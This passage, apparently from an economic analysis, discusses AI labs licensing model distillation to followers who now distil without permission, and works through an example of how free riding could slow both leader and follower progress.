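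A leader could also sell licences to distil its models, which followers now do without permission. Sequoia points out that other American developers lack a lawful way to train on the best American models. A licence would bring the leader some income and give law-abiding developers a better teacher model. But the price would have to cover the sales the leader lost to its new competitors, and a follower that could get the same outputs through false accounts might not pay it.

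If free riding did discourage investment, followers would suffer too. In the worked example, if the leader cut its speed from 1 to 0.5, its lead would shrink from 6 to 1, but the follower's progress would also slow, from 1 a month to 0.5. The follower's speed could not fall below what its own research could sustain.
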